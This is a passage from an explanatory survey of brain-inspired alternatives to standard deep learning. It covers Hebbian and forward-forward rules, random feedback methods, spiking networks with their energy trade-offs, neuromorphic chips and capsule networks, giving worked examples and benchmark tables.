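**Hebbian learning with competition.** Competition keeps the units in a layer from all learning much the same thing, as they would if each followed Oja's rule independently. SoftHebb, which researchers at Huawei extended to deep networks in 2022, converts the units' total inputs into shares that add up to one. With totals of 2, 1 and 0 and the standard setting, the shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each unit's update is η × share × (x − u w), where u is its total input. This is Oja's rule with a share in place of one of the activities. The most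 active unit applies its update unchanged, and the others reverse the sign of theirs, so they move away from the pattern that the most active unit is learning.

**Random feedback.** Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn when the error travels backward through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward ones. This is feedback alignment. Direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland introduced the same year, sends the output error to every hidden layer in a single step:

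δₗ = (Bₗ r) ⊙ φ′(aₗ)  and  ΔWₗ = −η δₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ

Here r is the output error, Bₗ is a fixed random matrix, aₗ is the layer's total input, φ′ is the slope of the unit's response at that input, hₗ₋₁ is the activity of the previous layer, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Backpropagation has the same form but replaces Bₗ with the layer's true effect on the output.

In the small network worked by hand earlier (input 2, weights 0.5 and 3, right answer 1), backpropagation turned an output error of 4 into an error of 12 at the hidden unit. With a random feedback weight of 0.7, the hidden unit instead receives 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, which is much smaller but has the right sign, so the loss still falls. With a feedback weight of −0.7, the first weight initially moves the wrong way, and the output climbs from 3 to about 5.2. Meanwhile the second weight, whose update is exact, falls from 3 to about 0.25,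 which brings the output back to 1. Forward weights tend to move towards the random feedback weights in this way, hence the word "alignment".

**A layer's own objective.** Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in December 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses a positive example, such as an image with its correct label written into the input, and the other uses a negative example, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer tries to give positive examples high "goodness", usually the sum of its squared activities, and negative examples low goodness. If G⁺ and G⁻ are the two values and θ is a threshold, the layer's loss is

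−log s(G⁺ − θ) − log s(θ − G⁻)

where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a standard layer whose units output zero when their input is negative, gradient descent on this loss changes the weight between an input x and a unit with activity h by

- 2η (1 − p) x h for a positive example
- −2η p x h for a negative example

where p = s(G − θ) is the layer's estimate that the example is positive. This is Hebb's rule with a multiplier, and with its sign reversed for negative examples. To classify an image, the network tries every label and picks the one with the highest goodness.

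With **auxiliary classifiers**, each layer or small block of layers has its own classifier that predicts the label from its activity. The layer or block learns by gradient descent on that classifier's loss, and no error passes to the layers below. Backpropagation still runs within each block, so this is the least strict form of local learning, but it has had the best results. In 2019 Eugene Belilovsky, Michael Eickenberg and Edouard Oyallon trained an 11-layer network block by block on ImageNet to the same accuracy as end-to-end backpropagation.

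### Early results on ImageNet

The first serious attempt to scale these methods was largely unsuccessful. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) compared several of them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some were nearly as accurate as backpropagation on the two smaller datasets. On ImageNet, feedback alignment classified 6.9% of images correctly, compared with 28.6% for backpropagation on the same network. Target propagation, a related method that sends desired activities backward instead of errors, classified at most 1.7% correctly.

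Even backpropagation scored low because Bartunov and colleagues deliberately used a weaker network. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, which a brain could not do exactly, so they gave each position its own weights. An ordinary convolutional network trained with backpropagation reached 36.1%.

SoftHebb did better four years later, without labels or feedback in its hidden layers. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network one layer at a time in a single pass over the training images, then trained a final classifier with labels. It reached 80.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.0% for the same network trained by backpropagation. A rule that needs no labels should do best on datasets like STL-10, which has few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and there SoftHebb beat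 supervised backpropagation by 76.2% to 74.5%.

On ImageNet, SoftHebb reached 27.3% accuracy with five hidden layers. The same network with random, untrained hidden layers reached 14.0%, so about half of the score came from the architecture and the final classifier. Random layers can even outperform trained ones. On STL-10 they scored 68.2%, compared with 54.8% for an older Hebbian method in which only the most active unit learns. Journé and colleagues lacked the computing power to train their ImageNet network with backpropagation, so the size of the gap between SoftHebb and backpropagation on that network is unknown. By then, much larger networks trained with backpropagation and without labels had passed 75% on ImageNet.

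### Better feedback, and a hidden failure

*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) reports the strongest recent result for random feedback and traces the method's weakness to its fixed matrices. A hidden unit's effect on the output depends on the current image, because different images activate different units in later layers. Backpropagation accounts for this, but a fixed matrix treats every image alike, and the mismatch grows as more layers separate the unit from the output.

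The NDFA method gives each hidden layer a small two-layer network that learns to predict the label from the layer's activity. NDFA calculates how this small network's outputs would change with that activity, and uses the result instead of the fixed matrix to translate the real output error. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly. The network is split into modules, with backpropagation inside each module and feedback alignment between them.

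| Network and task | Modules | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | NDFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 16 | 67.98 | 15.24 | 50.45 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 67.98 | 27.17 | 55.38 |
| ResNet-32, ImageNet | 3 | 69.22 | 44.20 | 61.28 |
| ViT-Tiny (a small transformer), ImageNet | 3 | 73.58 | 0.72 | 66.27 |

The first row is the fairest test of local learning because it splits the network into single layers, the finest division in the experiment. NDFA closed about two-thirds of the accuracy gap between direct feedback alignment and backpropagation, but it was still 17.5 points behind backpropagation. FDFA, an earlier method that learns its feedback matrices, had already reached 48.53% in the same setting, so most of the improvement was not new. The ImageNet results look better partly because the network is split into only three modules, so backpropagation still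 trains about ten layers at a time. NDFA's small networks are also auxiliary classifiers trained by backpropagation, so the method narrows the gap by using a technique from the least strictly local family.

Accuracy can also hide the fact that a network's deep layers have learned nothing useful. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, trained residual networks, whose blocks each add a correction to a running signal, on CIFAR-10. Backpropagation reached 60.7%, feedback alignment 34.5% and direct feedback alignment 29.7%. When they left every block at its random starting values and trained only the layers around the blocks, accuracy was 34.9%. Training the blocks with feedback alignment therefore did not improve accuracy, and training them with direct feedback alignment lowered it.

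The usual supporting evidence did not reveal this. Researchers commonly report a network-wide average of how closely a method's error signals point in the same direction as backpropagation's, and both methods had positive averages. In a four-block network, feedback alignment's signal matched backpropagation's almost perfectly in the last block (0.95 out of 1) but hardly at all in the first (0.01). The average made it look as if every layer received a moderately good signal.

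### How far behind forward-forward is

Published scores for forward-forward vary widely, mainly because the name now covers two kinds of method. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) found that versions close to Hinton's, which train each layer to separate positive from negative examples, scored 31–42% on CIFAR-10 with networks of 18 to 56 layers, compared with 95–96% for backpropagation. In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) reports 91.3% for a forward-forward network with seven convolutional layers and lists several others near 90%.

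Chen's network converts each layer's squared activities into a score for every class and trains the layer on the correct label, so each layer has an auxiliary classifier with fixed random weights. Wu and colleagues found that methods of this kind trailed backpropagation by only 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-10. The high scores therefore show that giving every layer the full label works fairly well, but they are weak evidence for Hinton's original objective.

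Language modelling shows the difference at larger sizes. Wu and colleagues trained transformers on web text, increasing the amount of data with model size, and measured perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 28 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens.

| Weights | Backpropagation | Auxiliary classifiers | Forward-forward |
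|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 16 million | 68 | 84 | 313 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-forward stopped improving after 51 million weights. Auxiliary classifiers kept improving, but the ratio of their perplexity to backpropagation's rose from 1.2 to 1.5. A model of 124 million weights is very small by current standards, and the trend gives no reason to expect the gap to close in larger models.

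### Two proposed causes, and what is proved

Wu and colleagues propose two reasons why forward-forward falls behind, one of which is that all its layers learn at the same time, so each one adapts to inputs that the layers below are still changing. Backpropagation also changes every layer at once, but all its updates are meant to reduce the same loss.

Their proof starts with one layer learning while the others stay frozen. The layer's loss falls steadily towards its minimum if activities are bounded, goodness changes smoothly, and the training examples push the weights in sufficiently different directions at the start. That last condition is plausible for very wide networks. When all layers learn together, and each layer's loss is not too sensitive to changes in its input, they prove that the average loss falls quickly to within a fixed distance of the minimum. That distance is only an upper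 bound, so the true gap could be zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and point to a toy experiment in which the loss did level off, at a height that depended on depth. The guarantees also hold only while the weights stay near their starting values, which they may not do in a long training run.

The other proposed cause is collapsing representations. Deeper layers may give nearly the same activity for every input, in which case their error signals all point the same way. Backpropagation would counteract this, because images that need different corrections at the output produce different errors in the layers below.

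The theorem behind this part assumes that each layer's weights are independent random draws from one distribution, that the activities are already close to collapse, and that each further layer tends, on average, to bring them closer. Under those conditions, similarity increases exponentially with depth. Trained weights are not independent random draws, so the theorem describes a danger in deep networks but does not prove that forward-forward training leads to it. The matching result for backpropagation, that its error signals stay diverse, assumes that small changes in a layer affect the output in nearly the same way for every input. Wu and colleagues call this assumption somewhat strong. They found that the variation between inputs shrank with depth in networks with random starting weights, but they did not prove that it stays small during training. Their headline claim, that the diversity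 of learning signals grows with depth under backpropagation but stays bounded under forward-forward, depends on all of these assumptions.

The experiments are more convincing than the theorems. In a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, strictly local forward-forward training reached 53.0%. Letting gradients flow within blocks of four layers raised this to 72.2%, and through all 12 layers to 78.7%. Backpropagation with the ordinary loss reached 85.7%. Locality therefore accounts for about 26 of the 33 points separating local forward-forward training from backpropagation, and the forward-forward objective for the rest. In a smaller network, spreading each weight update evenly over all available directions raised forward-forward from 47.4% to 57.7%, still 21 points behind backpropagation with the same treatment. Low diversity therefore seems to explain only part of the problem.

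### Synthetic tests flatter forward-forward

In June 2026 Chen found another reason to distrust small-scale results. Researchers often test learning rules on synthetic data, where a new network has to learn the labels that a small fixed "teacher" network gives to random inputs. Chen compared forward-forward with a backpropagation network of the same design, including a classifier at every layer. Forward-forward was 0.23 points behind with 5 classes and 2.00 points ahead with 50.

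Real images gave the opposite trend, with forward-forward 2.40 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 5.93 points behind on CIFAR-100. Chen argues that this is because extra classes in the synthetic task mostly add outputs, while extra classes of real objects also require finer distinctions, such as telling one kind of tree from another. CIFAR-100 allows a partial check because its images also carry 20 broader labels. After 50 passes through the data, the gap was 7.99 points with the broad labels and 11.35 with the fine ones. This supports Chen's explanation but doesn't settle it, because neither method had finished learning.

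### The argument from the brain

Many researchers pursue local rules because of evidence from the brain rather than benchmark scores. The human brain is the one known example of general intelligence, and it almost certainly doesn't run backpropagation as computers do. Backpropagation needs a copy of the forward weights, an error signal that travels separately from ordinary activity, and layers that wait for one another. By contrast, experiments have found Hebbian-like changes in real synapses and competition between neighbouring neurons throughout the cortex. On this view, some local rule is enough for general intelligence, and AI researchers should look for it.

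Some networks trained with local rules also produce activity resembling the brain's. Smith, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades*, reversed forward-forward's objective so that mismatched examples raise activity and matched ones lower it. The network developed responses to surprise that spread upward from its early layers, as they do in recordings from the visual cortex. Under certain conditions its rule is equivalent to a three-factor Hebbian rule, in which a signal broadcast to the whole network, as dopamine might be in the brain, determines whether active connections strengthen or weaken. The network scored 95% on MNIST, three points above a network with no hidden layer. Lin and colleagues found that networks trained with NDFA resembled recordings from the prefrontal cortex more closely than networks trained with backpropagation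 did. But different learning rules can produce similar activity, so these resemblances don't show which rule the brain uses.

One reply is that the brain may approximate backpropagation. Feedback alignment trains networks without using exact copies of the forward weights to send errors backward, and predictive coding comes close to backpropagation's gradients in wide networks. If the brain does something similar, copying its learning rule would not supply a missing ability, because computers can already run backpropagation.

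Even if the brain's learning rule differs from backpropagation, that is not evidence for any of the published candidates. Bartunov and colleagues argue that a realistic theory of learning in the brain should work on difficult tasks that people can learn, and by that test the poor ImageNet results count against the rules they tried. They also allow that the rules may need more tuning, or that people rely on something the networks lack, such as evolved brain structure. If the networks do lack something of that kind, a better learning rule might not be what AI needs most.

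A third reply is that the brain's limits do not apply to computers, which can copy weights exactly. Hinton, who had worked for decades on how the brain might learn, said in 2023 that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. One reason he gave was that LLMs hold far more general knowledge than any person in perhaps a hundredth as many connections. LLMs also see far more text than anyone could read, so the comparison is loose, but it weakens the assumption that the brain's method must be better.

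Local rules could still be worth using on computers if they saved time or memory. Lin and colleagues estimate that NDFA cuts the backward pass of a ResNet-32 training step from 3.45 to 0.78 milliseconds if every module can run in parallel. Memory savings are harder to find. In theory, forward-forward does not need to store every layer's activity, but on an 8-gigabyte graphics card Chen's version used 7.90 gigabytes and processed 138 images a second. Backpropagation with each batch of images split in two used 4.18 gigabytes and processed 157 images a second.

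## Spiking neural networks and neuromorphic chips

In a spiking neural network, a unit sends a brief pulse only when its input has built up past a threshold, as most neurons in the brain do. Units in ordinary networks send a number at every step. Supporters claim that spiking saves energy and that the timing of spikes carries information that ordinary networks lack. Neuromorphic chips, whose layout borrows from the brain, are built largely to run spiking networks.

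### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most spiking networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running total called the membrane potential. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, write one common version as

vₜ₊₁ = λvₜ − θsₜ + xₜ₊₁

where v is the potential, x is the input and λ is the share of the potential that survives each step. The spike s is 1 if the potential has reached the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Each spike subtracts θ from the potential. With λ = 0.8, θ = 1 and a constant input of 0.5, the neuron fires at every third step:

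| Step | Left over from the previous step | Potential after input | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | No |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.22 | Yes |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.48 | No |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.88 | No |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1.20 | Yes |

The leak makes the neuron ignore weak signals. With an input of 0.15 the potential levels off at 0.75, and the neuron never fires.

### Training with spikes, or adding them afterwards

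A spike has no useful gradient. At step 2 the potential was 0.90. A slightly larger weight might raise it to 0.91, but the neuron would still not fire, so its output would be the same. The slope of the output is therefore zero at almost every potential and infinite at the threshold. Backpropagation multiplies the error by this slope, so no useful error reaches the earlier layers.

A surrogate gradient gets around the problem by keeping the real spike in the forward pass and using a smooth, made-up slope in the backward pass. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) presented it as a flexible and efficient way to train these networks. One common choice of slope is 1/(1 + 10|v − θ|)². In the example, this slope is 0.25 at step 2, when the neuron is close to firing, and 0.03 at step 1, when it is not.

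Surrogate gradient training has drawbacks. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a connection's weight still changes only if the neuron sending signals through it spikes. Training must also store the network's past states, so memory use grows with the number of time steps. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) shows that surrogate gradients are generally not the gradients of any loss. They work in practice, but following them is not guaranteed to reduce any single quantity.

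Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a local learning rule that uses no gradients. It strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. The change shrinks as the gap between spikes grows, typically as e^(−gap/20 ms), so a 10-millisecond gap produces about 61% of the maximum change. Like Hebb's rule, it uses no information about the task. Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook used it to reach 95% accuracy on MNIST in 2015, a modest score for that test.

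Developers make many spiking networks by training an ordinary network and then replacing each unit with a spiking neuron that fires at a rate proportional to the unit's output. For example, an output of 0.6 becomes three spikes in five steps. This is a form of quantisation, the standard technique of rounding a network's numbers so that they take fewer bits. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, proved that an ordinary unit with T + 1 output levels can match a neuron of this kind that has no leak and runs for T steps. Five steps give six levels, which fit in three bits.

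### Does spiking save energy?

The usual calculation compares the energy that conventional and spiking networks use for arithmetic. On a chip with 45-nanometre features, a 32-bit multiply-accumulate (multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a total) takes about 4.6 picojoules. A spike is either present or absent, so a spiking network needs only the addition, which takes about 0.9 picojoules. If the network runs for 4 steps with 20% of its neurons firing at each step, it performs an average of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 additions per connection. These use 0.72 picojoules, about a sixth of the energy of one multiply-accumulate.

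The calculation leaves out the energy needed to fetch each weight from memory. *STEP* (2025), a benchmark of spiking transformers, uses 3.12 picojoules per bit for a 16-megabyte cache, or about 100 picojoules for a 32-bit weight. Reading from small memories beside the processor takes far less energy. Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026) assume in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs* that reading a number takes five times as much energy as an addition, or 4.5 picojoules here. The table applies both figures to the example, assuming one weight read per operation.

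| What the estimate includes | Ordinary network (pJ per connection) | Spiking network (pJ per connection) | Saving from spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 4.6 | 0.7 | 6.4 times |
| Plus weights from a small nearby memory | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.1 times |
| Plus weights from a 16 MB cache | 104.4 | 80.6 | 1.3 times |
| As above, if the ordinary network skips the half of its inputs that are zero | 52.2 | 80.6 | None: spiking uses 1.5 times as much |

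The last row is not unusual. In the image networks that Yan and colleagues tested, only about 9–34% of the ordinary network's activations were non-zero. The table also favors spiking because it leaves out the membrane potentials, which a spiking network must read and write at every step.

Yan and colleagues modelled these costs in more detail, pairing each spiking network with a quantised one that can represent the same number of levels. On a typical neuromorphic chip, sending one bit as a separate spike costs about 3 picojoules, mainly because each spike must carry its own routing information. Sending a bit as part of a dense block costs about 0.25. They found that with five time steps, spiking saves energy only if fewer than 5.7% of neurons fire at each step, far below the 20% in the usual example. Their results for VGG16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 were:

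| Time steps | Accuracy: quantised / spiking | Neurons firing per step | Spiking energy ÷ quantised energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.7% / 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 90.9% / 90.7% | 6.4% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 92.2% / 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% / 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 |

Spiking networks broke even on energy only where accuracy was poor. On CIFAR-100 they used more energy at every setting. These energy figures are estimates that the model calculated from firing rates in real runs, not measurements on a chip. *STEP* also found that a spiking transformer used slightly less energy on arithmetic than a quantised one but more overall. *Sustainable AI* (2025) found that, when both kinds of network are well optimised, ordinary ones usually use less energy unless spikes are very sparse and the number of steps is small.

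The best theoretical case for spiking comes from Kranzlmüller and colleagues, who compared the energy use of spiking and ordinary networks relative to how finely each could in principle divide its inputs. By that measure, spiking networks are more efficient once they are wide enough or their spikes are sparse enough. But the comparison assumed that ordinary networks never skip calculations involving zeros, and in tests on small random networks, the ordinary ones gained capacity with width much faster than the spiking ones.

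Supporters also cite savings of up to a thousandfold, which *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) attributes largely to sparse activity and to doing no work when the input does not change. Those conditions suit a sensor monitoring an empty room, but not an LLM, which has new text to process at every step. Many papers still count only the arithmetic in their estimates. *GC-LIF* (October 2026) leaves out all memory traffic and calls its figures "an optimistic bound on the spiking side".

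### Does timing carry something extra?

A neuron that can fire at any of five steps can produce 32 different patterns but only six different spike counts, so timing can carry more information than a firing rate. Networks converted by firing rate lose that advantage, and an ordinary unit can match it with a five-bit number. Some newer designs do use timing. *Matterhorn* (2026), a spiking transformer, encodes a value in the time of a neuron's first spike. The goal is to save energy by sending fewer spikes, though, and an ordinary unit could send the same value directly.

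Timing should matter most for data that arrives as events, such as the output of a camera that reports only changes in brightness. Laxmi Iyer, Yansong Chua and Haizhou Li tested this in 2021. On N-MNIST, a set of digits recorded with such a camera, an ordinary network reached 99.2% accuracy after the researchers merged the events into still frames, so the timing added almost nothing. On recordings of hand gestures, a learning rule that used spike timing beat one that ignored it. This shows that some tasks depend on timing, but ordinary recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, can also use the order of events. To show that spike timing gives an advantage, supporters would need a task on which a spiking network beats a recurrent network of the same size and loses its lead when the spike times are shuffled.

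Depth may also be a problem. Kranzlmüller and colleagues note that only the first layer of a spiking network receives continuous input. Later layers receive only spikes, so they can merge distinctions that the first layer made but cannot add finer ones, whereas every layer of an ordinary network can.

### Spiking language models

SpikeGPT, released in 2023, was an early attempt to train a language model with spikes from the start. It had 216 million weights, compared with 1.5 billion for OpenAI's GPT-2 four years earlier. Its developers estimated that it would need about 20 times fewer operations on a suitable chip.

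The largest models since then have started from ordinary transformers. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built SpikingBrain in 2025 by converting Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and training it further on about 150 billion tokens. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a smaller successor, converted from Qwen3-4B with only 14 billion further tokens. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and the third column gives scores for versions without spikes. The last column gives the average over seven or eight tests before and after adding spikes.

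| Model | Weights | Score without spikes: converted / original | Effect of adding spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | 7 billion | MMLU: 65.8 / 74.2 | 70.0 → 68.8 |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 76 billion, of which 12 billion are active per token | MMLU: 73.6 / 75.3 | 73.0 → 71.3 |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | Average of eight tests: 66.3 / 69.6 | 63.9 → 63.5 |

Adding spikes has little downside because these models use so little of the spiking neuron's behaviour. The developers removed the leak and collapsed the time steps, which leaves a unit that divides its activation by a threshold and rounds to a whole number. A suitable chip could unfold that number into spikes, one for each 1 in its binary form. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so it becomes two spikes, worth 4 and 1. On a graphics processor the number is not split into spikes, and the model runs as an ordinary quantised network.

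The models' best-known result, how quickly they start answering long prompts, comes from a form of attention that needs less computation, not from the spikes. Pan, Feng and colleagues report that SpikingBrain-7B starts answering a four-million-token prompt more than 100 times faster than Qwen2.5-7B, a figure they extrapolated from a measured 26.5-fold gain at one million tokens. In a test on a model with 1.7 billion weights and a prompt of 128,000 tokens, changing the attention cut the time to start answering from 12.6 to 4.7 seconds, and adding spikes made no difference.

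The energy savings are also unproven. The SpikingBrain paper estimates that each multiply-accumulate would take 0.034 picojoules, against 0.23 for an 8-bit one, but the estimate covers only arithmetic and assumes an ideal chip. For SpikingBrain2.0, the researchers simulated a 28-nanometre circuit that used 46.5% less power than a conventional 8-bit design at the same clock speed. This is better evidence, but the circuit processes each number bit by bit. If this takes longer, the energy saving would be smaller than the power saving and could disappear.

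### The chips, and who uses them

Neuromorphic chips reduce memory traffic by storing weights beside the cores that use them. Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip introduced in 2021, has 128 such cores and room for up to a million neurons. Its spikes can carry whole numbers instead of a single bit, which brings it closer to ordinary networks. In April 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of the chips into Hala Point, its largest neuromorphic computer according to *Mainstream AI workloads too resource-hungry?* (Pereira, 2024). Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. The human brain has about 75 times as many neurons and runs on roughly 20 watts. Intel installed the system at Sandia National Laboratories for research.

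*Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a review by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025, discusses what large neuromorphic systems would need. Several of the 23 researchers who wrote it build such systems, yet the review says that important challenges remain "at every level of the stack", from the hardware to the software that runs on it. According to a UTSA (2025) press release, the researchers expect a range of specialised hardware instead of one design that suits everything. Part of the difficulty is that graphics processors already run ordinary networks very well, and some argue that this has held spiking back more than any weakness in the idea.

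By late 2026 companies were selling neuromorphic chips mainly for devices with little power to spare. Jonathan Tapson, an executive at the chip maker BrainChip, argues in *Heterogeneous Computing in Space* (2026) for putting them on spacecraft, where power, weight and radio bandwidth are all limited. Antipov (2026), in *Роботам и дронам нужен не философ, а рефлекс* ("Robots and drones need a reflex, not a philosopher"), sees drones, cameras and sensors as the likely proving ground, and argues that the chips do best when a sensor watches for hours and almost nothing happens, not when the job is to multiply huge matrices as fast as possible. Training and running LLMs requires that kind of fast matrix multiplication.

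*Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the German firm SpiNNcloud, which sells to data centres, changed its name to Sparxity in October 2026. The company says it has built 70,000 of its SpiNNaker2 chips, deployed 12 racks and signed up 30 customers. Nvidia, by comparison, sells millions of AI processors. The new name refers to sparsity, and the company's selling point is that its chips skip unneeded work in AI models. Ordinary networks without spikes can benefit from that too.

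## Capsule networks

Capsule networks still use backpropagation, but they represent each part of an image with a small group of units instead of a single unit. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues meant them to replace convolutional networks, then the standard design for recognising images.

### What pooling throws away

In a convolutional network, each small pattern detector outputs a number for every position in the image. Many of these networks then apply max-pooling, which divides the positions into blocks and keeps only the highest number in each. With 2 × 2 blocks, a nose detector gives the same pooled output wherever in the block the nose appears, and three rounds of pooling merge 64 positions into one. Pooling helps the network tolerate small shifts, but it loses information about how the parts are arranged. A network that detects only the presence of two eyes, a nose and a mouth could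 mistake a jumbled face for a real one.

In an online question-and-answer session reported in KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014), Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and the fact that it works so well "a disaster". He also objected to how convolutional networks handle new viewpoints. They use the same detectors across the whole image, which deals with shifts but not with rotation, shearing or stretching. Covering those takes extra copies of the detectors or extra training images, and the number needed grows exponentially with each kind of distortion added. For example, ten settings for each of the four remaining ways to distort a flat image make 10,000 combinations.

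### From transforming auto-encoders to capsule vectors

*Transforming Auto-encoders* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang, 2011) introduced the capsule, which takes an image and outputs the probability that a particular part is present, along with the part's x and y position. In training, the network receives an image and a shift, such as three pixels to the right, and learns to produce the shifted image. Each capsule adds the shift to its x and y and draws its part at the new position, so the output is correct only if x and y track the part's position. The network had to be given the shift, and the method did not explain how parts combine into larger objects.

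Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, supplied that step. Their capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length is the probability that a part is present, and its direction encodes the part's pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. To keep the length below 1, the capsule "squashes" its total input s:

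v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) × (s / ‖s‖)

An input of length 0.1 becomes an output of length 0.01, and an input of length 10 becomes 0.99. The direction does not change.

A capsule for a part predicts the pose of each possible whole by multiplying its own vector by a learned weight matrix. The matrix represents the spatial relationship between the part and the whole, such as where a face lies relative to its nose. When a face tilts, the nose tilts with it, so the same matrix still predicts the right pose for the face. In principle, a capsule network that has learned this relationship from one angle can use it from any other.

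### Routing by agreement, worked through

If several parts predict the same pose for a whole, the whole is probably there. Routing by agreement uses this to decide which upper capsule each lower capsule should feed:

1. Each lower capsule computes a prediction, or vote, for every upper capsule.
2. It divides its influence among the upper capsules in shares that add up to one. The shares start out equal.
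3. Each upper capsule adds up the votes, weighted by their shares, and squashes the total to get its output.
4. The dot product of that output with each vote measures how well they agree. The algorithm adds it to a running score for that pair of capsules and recomputes the shares, with each share proportional to the exponential of its score.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose one lower capsule has detected a loop and another a stroke, which together could form a 9 or a 6. For a 9, both capsules vote for the pose (2, 0). For a 6, the loop capsule votes for (2, 0) and the stroke capsule for (0, 2), so they disagree.

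| | Share given to the 9 / the 6 | Total input to the 9 / the 6 | Output length of the 9 / the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | (2, 0) / (1, 1) | 0.80 / 0.67 |
| Round 2 | 0.66 / 0.34 | (2.63, 0) / (0.68, 0.68) | 0.87 / 0.48 |

After round 1, the output for the 9 is (0.8, 0), so its agreement with each vote is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The output for the 6 is (0.47, 0.47), and its agreement with each vote is 0.94. The exponentials of 1.6 and 0.94 give the new shares of 0.66 and 0.34. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds, and the third would change the lengths of the outputs to 0.92 and 0.16.

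The network computes the shares afresh for every image, so they are not weights. They resemble the attention shares in a transformer, but *STAR-CAPS* (Ahmed and Torresani, 2019) pointed out that the competition runs in the opposite direction. In attention, each receiving token divides its shares among the tokens it draws on, whereas in routing each sending capsule divides its shares among the capsules it might feed, which pushes every part towards a single whole.

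### The 2017 results

Sabour and colleagues tested a network, CapsNet, with 1,152 lower capsules and ten upper ones, one per digit. During training, extra layers also reconstructed the image from the correct digit's capsule. The table gives error rates on MNIST and on pairs of overlaid MNIST digits whose bounding boxes overlap by 80% on average.

| Network | Routing rounds | Redraws the image | MNIST error | Overlapping digits error |
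|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | None | No | 0.39% | 8.1% |
| CapsNet | 1 | No | 0.34% | Not reported |
| CapsNet | 3 | No | 0.35% | Not reported |
| CapsNet | 1 | Yes | 0.29% | 7.5% |
| CapsNet | 3 | Yes | 0.25% | 5.2% |

The MNIST result was among the best of its time for a single network, and CapsNet had 8.2 million weights against 35.4 million for the convolutional network. But the test has only 10,000 images, so the gap between error rates of 0.25% and 0.39% is 14 digits, and extra rounds of routing helped only when the network also redrew the image. The test on overlapping digits is better evidence for routing, since two more rounds cut the error by almost a third. When routing sends more of a stroke to the capsule for a 5, the other digit capsules receive less of it.

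Capsules also did better in a test of new viewpoints. Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network, CapsNet, and a convolutional network on digits that varied only in position, until each reached about 99.2% accuracy on similar digits. On affNIST, a set of slightly rotated, sheared and rescaled digits, CapsNet then got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error of 10.6%. Convolutional networks had about the same error when first applied to the dataset, but by 2017 the best were below 4%. Sabour and colleagues attributed the capsule networks' error to the backgrounds of the photographs, because a capsule network tries to account for everything in an image and one of reasonable size can't model so much clutter. They compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, a better approach in principle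 that still needed many small improvements.

### The cost of routing, and hardware built for something else

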